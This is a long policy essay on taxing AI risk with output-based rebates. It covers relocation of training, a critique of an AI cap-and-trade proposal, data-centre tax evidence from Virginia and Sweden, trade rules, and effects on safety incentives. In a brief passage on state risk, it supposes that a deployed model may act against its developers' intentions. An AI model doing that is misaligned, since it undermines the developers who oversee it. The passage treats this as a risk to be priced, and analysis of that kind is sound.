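Suppose a developer would owe $100 million in tax on a domestic training run of 10^26 operations, at the earlier rate of $1 million per 10^24 operations. It then serves 50 trillion tokens from domestic data centres and receives $80 million in rebates. If it trains at home, it pays a net $20 million. If it trains abroad but serves from the same data centres, it pays no tax and still receives $80 million. Training abroad saves it $100 million, the same amount as without the rebate.

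If the government pays the rebate only for models trained and taxed at home, a developer that trains abroad receives nothing, and its gain from leaving falls to $20 million. But a developer might then do nearly all of its training abroad and finish the model at home for a small tax. To prevent this, the government could scale the rebate to the share of training it had taxed, but it would need records of the foreign training. The condition also has little effect on a developer that serves most of its customers from other countries.

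A rebate on training computation keeps training at home by reducing the tax on it. If the government charges $1 million for every 10^24 operations and returns $0.8 million, the developer pays $0.2 million, the same as with an 80% discount. A run of 10^27 operations would owe $200 million instead of $1 billion. If the government instead taxed assessed risk and based the rebate on average risk per operation, developers would still gain by making each operation less dangerous. But a developer with average risk per operation could make its training run ten times as large and still owe nothing.

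A token tax based on the customer's location gives companies no reason to move their servers, so pairing it with a rebate for domestic serving would be an ordinary industrial subsidy.

### An AI cap-and-trade proposal

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, which Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi published in January 2026 and revised in May, comes closer to an output-based rebate than any of the tax bills. Large AI companies would need allowances for the power they use to run their models. Bornstein and Bedi surmise that companies would relocate if they had to buy all of these allowances, which they call "AI leakage". They do not estimate how many would go. To prevent it, they would give each company free allowances by a formula borrowed from carbon markets:

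A = O × B × C

A is the company's allocation, O is its output in FLOPs, and B is the benchmark in watts per FLOP. C is an assistance factor, which the government could set above 1 to prevent leakage or below 1 to penalise, for example, monopolistic conduct. A company with an efficiency of E watts per FLOP can perform F = A/E operations with its free allowances, and it can sell any allowances it doesn't need.

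The scheme covers only inference, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on the computation used to develop AI would harm leading research. They roughly estimate that the largest training runs are approaching 10^27 operations, about as many as OpenAI uses to answer a year's prompts. A developer could carry out ten such runs without needing an allowance.

That exclusion follows from the scheme's purpose, which is to make AI more efficient, reduce its emissions and help smaller companies compete. Bornstein and Bedi think less concentrated computing power would ease some fears about very advanced AI, but the formula doesn't measure catastrophic risk. They also briefly suggest something closer to a risk tax, a deposit that a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. Such a refund would not require defining a unit of output, but it would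 come too late to deter a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

FLOPs are an odd measure of output, even for promoting efficiency, because they are an input to an answer, as coal is an input to steel. The scheme rewards a company for using less power per operation but not for using fewer operations per answer. Bornstein and Bedi praise DeepSeek for techniques such as using only part of a model at a time, which saves operations, but under their formula those savings would reduce DeepSeek's free allowances.

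They also expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and total computation to fall with it. But a company's free allowances cover O × C × B/E operations, so if B and E both fall by 20%, the number of free operations stays the same.

### Does computation fall?

Bornstein and Bedi offer a theorem to show that their scheme reduces computation. In their model, a company chooses the number of operations x to maximise

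u = −1/xᵏ − ax + by

The first term is the model's error, which falls as the company uses more computation, and k sets how quickly. Each operation costs a. The company sells allowances for y operations at a price of b each, or buys them if y is negative, and x + y cannot exceed F. Without the scheme, the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Under the scheme, each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b. The full cost of an operation is therefore a + b, and the best choice becomes x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always smaller. If k = 1 and a and b are both 0.01, computation falls 29%, from 10 to 7.07.

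The proof holds F fixed, although the allocation formula ties it to computation. If O is the company's current use, then F = xBC/E, and each additional operation brings more free allowances. *AI Cap-and-Trade* does not work out this case, but substituting that value of F into its equations gives a cost per operation of

a + b(1 − BC/E)

| | Cost per operation | Computation used |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0.010 | 10 |
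| Fixed allocation, as in the theorem | 0.020 | 7.07 |
| Allocation follows use, BC/E = 0.9 | 0.011 | 9.5 |
| Allocation follows use, BC/E = 1 | 0.010 | 10 |
| Allocation follows use, BC/E = 1.2 | 0.008 | 11.2 |

When BC = E, a company receives exactly the allowances each operation requires, so the scheme does not affect how much computation it uses. When BC/E is 1.2, the company receives allowances for 120 operations for every 100 it performs, and it uses more computation to sell the surplus. Companies cannot all do this at once, because if they all had allowances to sell, the price would fall to zero and use would return to 10.

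As in the profit model, companies would still gain from lowering their intensity, because a lower E would leave them more allowances to sell. Here they would lower it by using less power per operation.

Bornstein and Bedi suggest measuring output as the EU does, with a two-year rolling average and 15% adjustments. Averaging delays the reward for extra computation. If the allocation follows the average of the previous two years, an extra operation earns half its allowances next year and half the year after. For a company that discounts future income by 10% a year, these allowances are worth 87% as much as allowances received immediately. The company would use 9.4 units of computation instead of 10 if BC = E, and 10.2 instead of 11.2 if BC/E = 1.2. If it doubted that the scheme would last, it would discount the future allowances further, and its computation would move closer to the theorem's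 7.07 units.

The 15% rule weakens the effect more, because the theorem's reasoning holds as long as average use stays within 15% of its earlier level, and the 29% cut it predicts falls outside that range. With BC = E and an earlier level of 10, a company would do best to cut its use to 8.5, where it could sell allowances for the 1.5 units it had saved. A larger cut would reduce its allocation to match its use and leave it nothing to sell.

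Growing companies would exceed the top of the range. Roytburg puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at more than $70 billion in May 2026, up from roughly zero two years earlier. If a company's computation grew even a small fraction as fast, its use would soon exceed the 15% limit, and its allocation would rise too.

A permanently fixed allocation would make the theorem hold, but like grandfathered carbon allowances it would do nothing to keep inference at home.

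## Whether a rebate would keep AI activity at home

A developer decides where to operate by comparing the total cost in each place. A rebate lowers the cost of staying, so it can affect that decision even if it leaves the reward for safety unchanged.

### The cost of staying and the cost of moving

Suppose developer A sells 500 million units a year, each of a million tokens. At $2.00 per unit it owes $1.0 billion in tax, and the $1.60 rebate returns $0.8 billion, so it pays a net $0.2 billion. If A moves abroad, it pays no tax and receives no rebate, but it has to find new data centres, replace staff who won't go and win back customers who want a domestic supplier. It stays if

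tax − rebate ≤ yearly cost of moving

If moving costs the equivalent of $0.5 billion a year, A leaves without the rebate and stays with it.

Most of the cost of moving comes at the start, so its yearly equivalent depends on how long A expects the tax to last. For a company that needs a 10% return, spending $5 billion once is equivalent to spending $0.5 billion a year forever. If A expects the tax to last only five years, it would have to save about $1.3 billion a year to recover the $5 billion. In that case, A would stay at home even without a rebate.

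The rebate is also larger than necessary, since $0.5 billion a year would have kept A at home. A fixed payment of that amount, made on condition that A stays, would work as well as one that rises with output and would not make tokens cheaper. The output-based rebate is better only against a different kind of leakage, in which A stays but loses customers to the foreign rival.

Most of the waste comes from paying developers that would have stayed anyway. Suppose five developers each owe $1.0 billion and differ only in their cost of moving:

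| Yearly cost of moving | Without the rebate | With the rebate | Rebate received |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | Leaves | Leaves | $0 |
| $0.5 billion | Leaves | Stays | $0.8 billion |
| $1.2 billion | Stays | Stays | $0.8 billion |
| $2.0 billion | Stays | Stays | $0.8 billion |
| $3.0 billion | Stays | Stays | $0.8 billion |

The rebate costs the government $3.2 billion a year and keeps one developer that would otherwise have left. Of that, $2.4 billion goes to three developers that would have stayed anyway. The government's net revenue falls from $3.0 billion to $0.8 billion. If it knew each developer's cost of moving, it could pay $0.9 billion to the most mobile one and $0.5 billion to the next, keep all five and still collect $3.6 billion. Carbon markets could have gained from similar targeting. But only the developers know what moving would cost them, and each has a reason to understate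 the cost.

### What Virginia's tax break bought

Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and it has spent heavily to attract them. Qualifying operators pay no sales tax on servers, cooling systems and similar equipment. *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, estimates that the exemption induced "up to 90 percent" of the economic activity of the data centres that used it.

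JLARC based that estimate only on cost, not on observations of what operators chose. It calculated that the exemption was worth 21% of the data centres' operating costs over 20 years, then converted that share into an effect using a scale that the economist Timothy Bartik had built from incentives across the United States. Bartik's review of the research, *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), concludes that typical incentives change the decisions of only 2–25% of the firms that receive them. Virginia's exemption is unusually large, so its effect could well be above that range. The difference matters to taxpayers because at 90% the state pays for ten data centres to gain nine, while at 25% it pays for four to gain one.

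A's rebate is worth about 27% of its $6.00 production cost, slightly more than Virginia's exemption is worth to a data centre. If developers responded as data centres did, the rebate would determine where most of them operate. But the data centres were choosing between sites within one country, and moving from one American state to another doesn't require new visas, a new currency or a different legal system. Operators told JLARC that the exemption decided their choice when two sites had similar costs, and Virginia widened it in 2010 partly because Google and Apple had recently chosen North Carolina.

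Data centre growth in Virginia sped up as the exemption widened, but cloud computing was growing everywhere at the time. Data centres using the exemption accounted for 72% of announced investment, so more than a quarter came without it.

Legislators originally expected the exemption to cost about $2.1 million a year, but by the 2025 budget year it cost $1.9 billion, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026). Five companies received 82% of the benefit in 2023. Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) reports that a later JLARC audit found that data centres receive the largest share of the state's incentives but support few long-term jobs.

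Cardinal News (2026) argues that only abolishing the exemption would show whether Virginia had been giving money away. The state came close to doing so in 2026, when its Senate proposed ending the exemption from 2027. Its House wanted to keep it until 2035 with clean-energy conditions. They compromised by keeping the exemption and adding the electricity tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour.

That tax is a poor test of whether data centres would leave, because operators still gain more from the exemption than they lose to the tax. The tax on an AI chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, is about $135 a year if the chip runs continuously. If the chip costs $30,000, the exemption saves its owner $1,800 at Northern Virginia's 6% sales tax, or $450 a year over four years. Statewide, the exemption costs about three times the tax's $600 million annual ceiling. The tax is also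 due to end after two years, and few companies would move a data centre to avoid a small, temporary charge.

A shortage of electricity makes the effect of any tax harder to see. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) found that it would be difficult to build enough infrastructure to meet even half of the unconstrained demand from data centres. If a tax drives one project away, another may take its place in the queue for power. The state would then lose little activity, although the company that left would still do its computing elsewhere. According to VACo, the association of Virginia's counties, the same audit offered legislators the option of letting the exemption expire to slow the industry's growth. JLARC evidently expects the exemption to affect how much operators build, though the size of the effect is unknown.

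### Sweden's electricity tax

The effect of ending tax relief can be studied in Sweden. In 2017 the country cut the electricity tax for larger data centres by about 97%, to roughly half an öre per kilowatt-hour. It ended the relief in July 2023, when the full rate was 39.2 öre. The repeal raised operators' tax by about 3.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times Virginia's new tax.

Large investments continued after the repeal. In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would spend 33.7 billion kronor (about $3.2 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure in Sweden over two years, and a year later the investment company Brookfield announced plans for up to 95 billion kronor. So the relief was not essential for every large project, but it is unclear how much more companies would have built with it, especially since the repeal came just as demand for AI computing surged. Sweden also has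 cheap, low-carbon electricity and a cool climate, which a company would lose by going elsewhere.

### Research tax credits

Training a new model is more like doing research than running a data center. American states have competed for research since Minnesota introduced a tax credit for it in 1982. Wilson (2009), in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, asked whether these credits increase total research or only move it between states. He estimated how research spending in each state responded to the after-tax cost of research there and in competing states nearby.

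When the cost of research in a state fell by 1%, research spending there rose by about 2.5% in the long run, and it fell by about the same amount when the cost in competing states dropped by 1%. The credits raised research spending in the states that offered them, but nearly all of the gain came from other states, so the national effect was close to zero.

If AI training responded as strongly as these estimates imply, a tax that added 10% to its cost would eventually lose the taxing country about a quarter of its training. A rebate that removed the extra cost would prevent that loss. The response to a national tax should be weaker, though, because researchers can move between neighbouring states without changing countries. Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen's *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (2002) found that in nine OECD countries, a 10% fall in the cost of research raised national research spending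 by just under 10% in the long run. That increase includes research that companies would not otherwise have done anywhere, so relocation accounts for only part of it.

Neither estimate distinguishes between moving researchers and moving their equipment. A company that shifts research spending between states may have moved a laboratory, hired in a different office or relabelled existing work. An AI developer has more freedom than most research firms because its staff can run experiments on computers thousands of miles away.

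### What a developer can move

**Training** is probably the easiest physical activity to move, because a training run doesn't need to be near customers and a developer can choose a new location for each one. But a run needs a very large number of connected chips in one place, or in a few places with fast links between them, and few countries have enough spare chips and power.

**Serving** is more closely tied to where customers are. Some want quick responses, and others must keep data in a particular country. Many uses are less demanding, though, so a cloud company can send those requests to any data centre with spare capacity.

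AI staff are slow to move because of their families, homes and immigration status. A large community of AI researchers is also an advantage that a rival country can't buy quickly. But training can still move abroad while the staff stay, since they can supervise it remotely.

A developer can move **intellectual property** abroad without moving chips or employees, by changing which subsidiary owns a model and receives the licence fees. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, notes that a European customer of OpenAI contracts with its Irish subsidiary or its American parent.

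A company could therefore move its training abroad and still collect a payment for keeping its headquarters or patents in the country, or a rebate on tokens served at home. Faivre and Cen warn that taxing data centres' electricity or water may lead AI companies to "shop" for low-tax jurisdictions and move computation offshore. They do not estimate how much computation would move.

Whether a site is already built also matters. An operator that has paid for land, buildings and power lines can't take them abroad, so it will put up with a fairly high tax before abandoning them. But it can choose where to build its next site almost without regard to the last one. The experts consulted for the *Data Center Academic Report* (2022) expected many developers to drop Virginia from consideration for future investments if the exemption ended, but did not predict that existing data centres would close.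 Some of these experts work in the industry and gain from the exemption, but the distinction between new and existing sites is plausible.

JLARC found that data centre operators replace or upgrade their equipment every three to five years. Each time, they can put the new chips somewhere else and use the old building for less valuable work. A government could save money by paying rebates only for new sites, whose location is still undecided, but this would encourage operators to move, because new chips would earn the rebate only if they went into a new building.

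New sites also require a long-term guarantee of the rebate. The *Data Center Academic Report* describes developers planning investments up to 20 years ahead and already worrying in 2022 about the exemption's expiry in 2035. At a 10% discount rate, a rebate guaranteed for ten years is worth about 72% as much as one guaranteed for 20, and a rebate that the legislature must renew every year is worth much less. A long guarantee would persuade more developers to build, but the government would have to keep paying them for years even if it discovered that the rebate was too generous.

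### Threats and actual moves

Developers have threatened to leave over regulation more often than they have left. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. Meta withheld some Llama models from European users in 2024, blaming uncertain regulation. But withholding a product from a market doesn't move its development, and it wouldn't reduce a tax on training done elsewhere.

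Companies warned that an earlier California bill would drive AI developers out of the state. The state's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October before it sold shares to the public, still lists its main office in San Francisco. This is weak evidence about whether a risk tax would make developers leave, because the law mostly requires them to publish safety plans and report incidents, and complying costs them far less than $1 billion a year.

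The clearest case of training moving abroad comes from China, and the cause was a shortage of chips. American export controls prevented Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips for use at home. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in data centres in Southeast Asia, where they could use those chips legally. The companies, their owners and most of their staff stayed in China.

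This episode is a better guide to how developers would respond to a high tax than the threats to relocate are. When training at home became difficult enough, large developers were training elsewhere within a few years, without having to move their companies. An outright lack of chips is a stronger push than most taxes, but the episode shows that moving training can cost a developer much less than moving the company.

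### Testing Anthropic for trade exposure

Anthropic's share offering makes it possible to apply the carbon eligibility tests to a leading AI developer. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese newswire report on the filing. If all of that revenue counts as exports and Anthropic represents the whole industry, trade intensity is at least 33%, and imports of foreign AI services would raise it further. The Waxman-Markey bill required only 15%, and the EU's old rule, which let industries qualify on trade alone, required 30%.

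The bill's cost test (5% of sales, or 20% regardless of trade) gives a less stable result. A legislature applying it to AI could count either the tax or the cost of computing. Suppose Anthropic owed $1 billion a year, the charge on a training run of 10^27 operations at the earlier rate.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $33.1 billion in the first nine months |
| $1 billion tax as a share of revenue | 22% | 3% or less |
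| Computing cost as a share of revenue | 160% | 48% in the second quarter |

The revenue figures up to June and the 48% come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The nine-month total adds third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion from Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The 2025 computing cost of $7.33 billion comes from Reuters' reporting on the draft filing, as summarised in Dina (2026), *We must pay Google the difference*.

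If the test counted the tax, Anthropic would pass on its 2025 revenue even with no foreign customers, but fail on its 2026 revenue despite having many. If the test counted computing, it would pass easily in both years. Carbon regulators could use several years of data because cement sales change slowly. AI developers change so quickly that an average over several years would not describe their current business.

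The EU's current formula would work even worse. It divides emissions by value added, which is roughly sales minus purchases from other companies. If Anthropic bought nearly all of its computing from others in 2025, its value added was negative. Its risk intensity would then be negative too, so it would fail the test in the year when it could least afford the tax. The EU's threshold of 0.2 has no meaning for risk points in any case.

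These tests also miss most of what determines whether Anthropic would move. Foreign revenue shows where customers are, but the tax depends on where the company trains or serves its models. A developer could train abroad without having any foreign customers, or serve many foreign customers entirely from home. Eastmoney also reports that distributors such as Amazon and Google accounted for about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales. Both run data centres in many countries, so they might be able to serve those customers from abroad even if Anthropic did not move. In carbon markets, too, overall trade exposure did not predict which firms expected to relocate.

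Contracts matter more, and neither test includes them. According to Dina, Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and about 80% of that is spending it can't cancel or must pay regardless of use. The committed part comes to roughly $41 billion a year. By late October Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. If the contracts require Anthropic to use American data centres, moving abroad would mean paying for both those and their foreign replacements, and avoiding a $1 billion tax would not come close to justifying that.

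But a contract with Google or Amazon ties a developer to a supplier, not necessarily to a country. If the contract lets Anthropic choose among the supplier's data centres, Anthropic could fulfil its commitment abroad, and moving a training run might cost little. A government deciding which developers need a rebate would learn more from the contracts' location clauses than from export statistics. It would also have to consider computing that developers have not yet ordered, since existing contracts do not tie that to a location.

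The tests also don't measure competition from foreign rivals. A developer whose customers have no good foreign alternative can pass the tax on to them, so it has less reason to leave. Its share of foreign sales may be high because its rivals are weak, but under the tests, those sales count as a sign of vulnerability.

### Taxes that survive a move

A government can also avoid the problem by choosing a tax that a developer would still owe after moving its computers abroad. Wossnig examined this by simulating an automating economy that buys its AI from a foreign owner, as Britain buys from American companies. In the simulation, the owner charges more than its services cost to provide, and the excess leaves the country as a licence fee worth about 13% of national output.

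Wossnig compared a 10% levy on the value of AI services sold in the country with a 30% tax withheld from the licence fees sent abroad. He then reduced the share of the AI's computing done in the country from 100% to 20%. The levy still raised about 3.7% of national output and the withholding tax about 3.9%. Ordinary corporate tax raised almost nothing wherever the computing was done, because the licence fee is a deductible cost.

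The result follows from how the taxes are defined. Neither depends on where the servers are, so moving them cannot reduce the tax. Wossnig acknowledges this and treats it as the purpose of the simulation. He also sets the share of computing done at home, so no company in the simulation weighs its tax bill against the cost of moving. The simulation can show which taxes would still raise money after a move, but not how many developers would move or whether a rebate would stop them.

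In another version, the foreign owner can record part of its licence income in a low-tax country. As this becomes easier, revenue from the full set of taxes falls from about 7.6% of output to 5.3%. Wossnig concludes that such taxes need strong rules on where companies record their income.

He argues, without simulating it, that relocation is a much more serious objection to an American tax on the companies that provide tokens. The leading developers are based in the United States, so the tax would fall on them and spare their foreign competitors. Britain could tax the same services when British customers buy them, wherever the models run.

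A levy on British customers would still apply if a developer moved training from Oregon to Norway, but only because it doesn't depend on where or how carefully the developer trains. This makes its resistance to relocation less reassuring for a risk tax.

### When other countries pay too

So far, A's alternative has been an untaxed country that offers nothing. If the foreign government pays A a subsidy to come, A stays only if

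rebate ≥ tax − yearly cost of moving + foreign subsidy

With a tax of $1.0 billion and a moving cost of $0.5 billion, a foreign subsidy of $0.4 billion raises the rebate needed to keep A at home to $0.9 billion, more than the $0.8 billion A receives. A subsidy of $0.6 billion raises the rebate needed to $1.1 billion, so the home government would have to refund the entire tax and pay A another $0.1 billion.

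American states have competed for data centres with tax exemptions. Virginia responded to North Carolina, and by 2019 JLARC counted 28 states with a sales-tax exemption for data centres and five with no sales tax. Once most states offer the same relief, it attracts few companies to any of them, but a state that withdraws it alone is at a disadvantage. Wilson's finding about research credits suggests the same outcome for AI rebates. Each country could keep some activity by matching its rivals' rebates, but together the countries would pay developers large sums and barely change where developers work.

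Virginia's local governments also compete, by lowering their taxes on computer equipment. But the Fredericksburg Free Press reports that five neighbouring localities, including Stafford County and the city of Fredericksburg, set a common rate of $1.25 per $100 of equipment value. An operator can no longer get a lower rate by choosing among the five, though it can still go elsewhere in Virginia. Countries could similarly agree to limit their AI rebates, but the agreement would have to include the places developers could realistically move to.

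### Subsidy rules for services and goods

International law restrains this kind of competition much more for steel than for AI services. The World Trade Organization's subsidies agreement covers goods. If a government subsidises steel and the exports injure another country's producers, that country can impose an extra duty on the steel. The agreement also bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods instead of imports.

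Tokens sold over the internet are probably services, which come under a separate WTO agreement from goods. Governments committed in that agreement to negotiate rules on subsidies that distort trade in services, but they have never agreed on any. A country harmed by another's AI rebate can ask for consultations, but the agreement doesn't provide for an extra duty like the one on subsidised steel. Tokens also don't pass through customs, where such a duty would be collected.

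Trade rules still set some limits. If a country has promised to treat foreign suppliers of computer services as well as its own, it may breach that promise by denying the rebate to a foreign company's domestic data centre. A rebate open to domestic data centres whoever owns them would be safer, and it would not normally have to cover companies serving customers from abroad. If the government paid the rebate only for tokens produced on domestically made chips, the rules on trade in goods would also apply, because the rebate would favour domestic chips over imported ones.

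Lawyers would also dispute whether the rebate was a subsidy at all. Under the agreement on goods, a tax break counts as a subsidy if the government gives up revenue that would otherwise be due, so the answer depends on what the normal tax is. The National Taxpayers Union argues similarly that exempting data centres' servers from sales tax is ordinary treatment, not a favour, because states usually exempt business equipment. That defence would be harder to make for an AI rebate, because the same law would establish the risk tax as normal and then return part of it. Developer B, which trains more carefully, would receive $0.40 more per unit than it pays, and that is a payment by any definition.

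The EU has stricter rules. Its state aid controls cover services as well as goods, so a member state that gave selective rebates to AI developers would generally need the Commission's approval. Since 2023 the Commission has also been able to investigate foreign subsidies to companies that do business in the EU, including sellers of services. If the subsidies distort competition there, it can impose conditions on the company or block it from buying a European firm. An American developer that received $0.8 billion a year in rebates and sold to European customers could therefore be investigated, even though the WTO has no comparable rule.

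## Whether the incentive to train more safely survives

A developer can lower its taxed risk by making each unit of output safer or by doing less, which may mean selling fewer tokens, training fewer models or advancing more slowly. In the profit model, an output-based rebate with a fixed benchmark keeps the incentive to make output safer but removes most of the incentive to do less.

In the earlier industry of average developers, total risk without a tax is 85.4 points. The tax with a lump-sum rebate removes 45.4 of them, 36.6 through safer output and 8.8 through lower sales. With the output-based rebate, safer output still removes 36.6 points, but lower sales remove only 2.4.

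### Removing dangerous abilities

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it had made safer without shrinking it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the model's hacking ability to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in its later reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks. It then tested two versions of the model by asking them to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%.

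Kimi K3.1 Pro remained competitive for ordinary work. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Moonshot did this without a tax, but a tax would have rewarded it. Suppose developer A's 0.5 risk points per unit all came from hacking and fell in proportion to the test score. Removing the data would then save A about 21 cents per unit, with or without the output-based rebate.

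Moonshot could also have stopped training earlier. The model's hacking ability rose steadily as the company scaled up the later stages of training, and the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, which solved 33.3%. Stopping earlier would probably have kept that ability lower, but Moonshot would also have given up coding skills that help it sell tokens. A rebate on each token increases the money a company loses by giving up those sales.

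But removing training data is a one-off cost, so higher sales can also make removal more worthwhile. Suppose cleaning its data costs A the equivalent of $160 million a year and saves it $0.40 per unit in tax. If A sells 300 million units under the plain tax, cleaning would save it only $120 million, so it doesn't clean the data. If the rebate raises its sales to 500 million units, cleaning would save it $200 million, so it cleans the data.

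### Risk that does not grow with output

The lost reduction in sales matters more if danger grows with output. The danger of fraud probably does, since more answers give criminals more chances. The risk of losing control of an AI system may depend much more on what the system can do than on how many tokens its developer sells.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, separates two parts of that danger. State risk accrues for each month that a model of a given capability is in use. Step risk accrues for each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. The rate of catastrophe per month is

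hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is capability, h is state risk per month, and k is step risk per unit of capability gained. Speed is how fast capability rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both kinds of risk. The number of tokens does not appear. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also omits output, and its risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety.

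These are assumptions. Gan includes state risk because a model in use has repeated opportunities to be misused or to act against its developers' intentions. A model with more users presumably has more of these opportunities. But if half of the danger comes from gains in capability, as in Gan's baseline, a charge per token does not cover that half.

The rebate can then also weaken the incentive for safety. Suppose the taxed risk belongs to the AI model as a whole, and A can lower it by running a monitor that checks every answer. The monitor saves A $120 million a year in tax regardless of how much A sells, but costs $0.30 per unit. A would run it when selling 300 million units, because it would cost $90 million, but not when selling 500 million, because it would cost $150 million.

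### Going slower

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the same model of danger to three competing laboratories. When they race, they go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Making every racing laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, instead of 5%, lowers that probability only to 53.6%. If a common rule made all three slow down to the pace that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 4.1%.

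The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these results describe a scenario. In that scenario, slowing down achieves far more than safety spending during a race. Slowing down works because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. If researchers learned nothing, slower progress would only prolong exposure to state risk.

In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster. An output-based rebate on tokens would not reduce that gain either.

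A country acting alone might not be able to use the stronger remedy of slowing capability research. When one laboratory in Gan's model slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. In the single-laboratory model, a regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how long any capability may be delayed. Within those limits, shifting resources from customer service to safety research, mainly in the early months, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best tested rule that also slows capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. The incentive that the rebate preserves could therefore provide most of the safety available to a government that cannot ask customers to wait years for new capabilities.

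### The first developer to reach a new capability

Sammet and Wale, who wrote their proposal for an AI governance hackathon, would tax training according to a model's number of parameters and the amount of data used. In their example, the tax would be $1 billion on a model like ChatGPT and almost nothing on a small model that detects skin cancer. A reader objected that the first company to reach a new level of AI capability adds more risk than the companies that follow it, whereas each motorist does the same amount of harm. This objection applies to any uniform charge.

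Suppose the first developer adds $1 billion of expected harm and each of four followers adds $100 million. If each pays the average of $280 million, the first developer pays $720 million too little and each follower pays $180 million too much. A charge per token might match the added harm even less closely, because a follower with a cheap model could sell more tokens than the first developer.

Moonshot applies similar reasoning to its own releases. It says that open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. In Moonshot's tests, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks. Removing the data therefore moved K3.1 Pro from above V4.1-Flash to below it, which a score based only on K3.1 Pro's own abilities would not show.

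Followers still pose risks. A leader that keeps its model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, but a follower can't recall its model's weights once it has published them. The UK's AI Security Institute puts open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones but warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Followers also push the leader to hurry. In Gan's racing model, each laboratory races harder when there are more laboratories.

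The best reply is to use two charges. A government could tax the risk from using AI, with an output-based rebate, and separately charge for training runs that would advance the frontier. It would not rebate the second charge according to output or computation, but it could return the money as a lump sum. A reader of Sammet and Wale's proposal suggests a levy that starts at, say, 30% of the leading model's size and rises from there, so that a developer would pay less by waiting until another developer had gone first.

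But a charge without a rebate restores the incentive to leave. With the rebate, A pays a net $0.2 billion a year and stays, because moving would cost $0.5 billion. An unrebated frontier charge of $0.6 billion raises its payment to $0.8 billion, so A leaves or, more cheaply, trains its next model abroad. Even if the charge stopped the training run, an untaxed rival five months behind would reach the same capability five months later. In Gan's scenario, if the whole industry took one month longer, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

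A government with a large home market could limit this problem by taxing any frontier model sold there, but the tax would miss a model that a developer trained abroad and used only in-house.

The same reader doubts that a tax is the right tool. Prices work well for billions of polluters, but probably fewer than five companies have a realistic chance of building human-level AI first. The reader would require each of them to get permission from an international body before training a model beyond the state of the art. With so few companies, a regulator can judge each run separately, and losing the price signal matters less.

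### When dearer compute makes AI safer

A tax on training compute makes both safety work and performance more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what developers do about this when they are racing. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between the two:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

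A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If a disaster happens, no developer gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss.

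When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a higher price leads a developer to halve its compute for both purposes. If θ is 2, the odds of safety rise from 4 (an 80% chance) to about 5.7 (85%), because the weaker system is much easier to control. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall to about 3.4 (77%), because the lost safety work matters more.

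A rebate on training computation cancels the price increase and any effect, good or bad, that the increase had on safety. A tax on assessed risk gives a clearer incentive, because safety work that lowered the assessment would also lower the tax owed.

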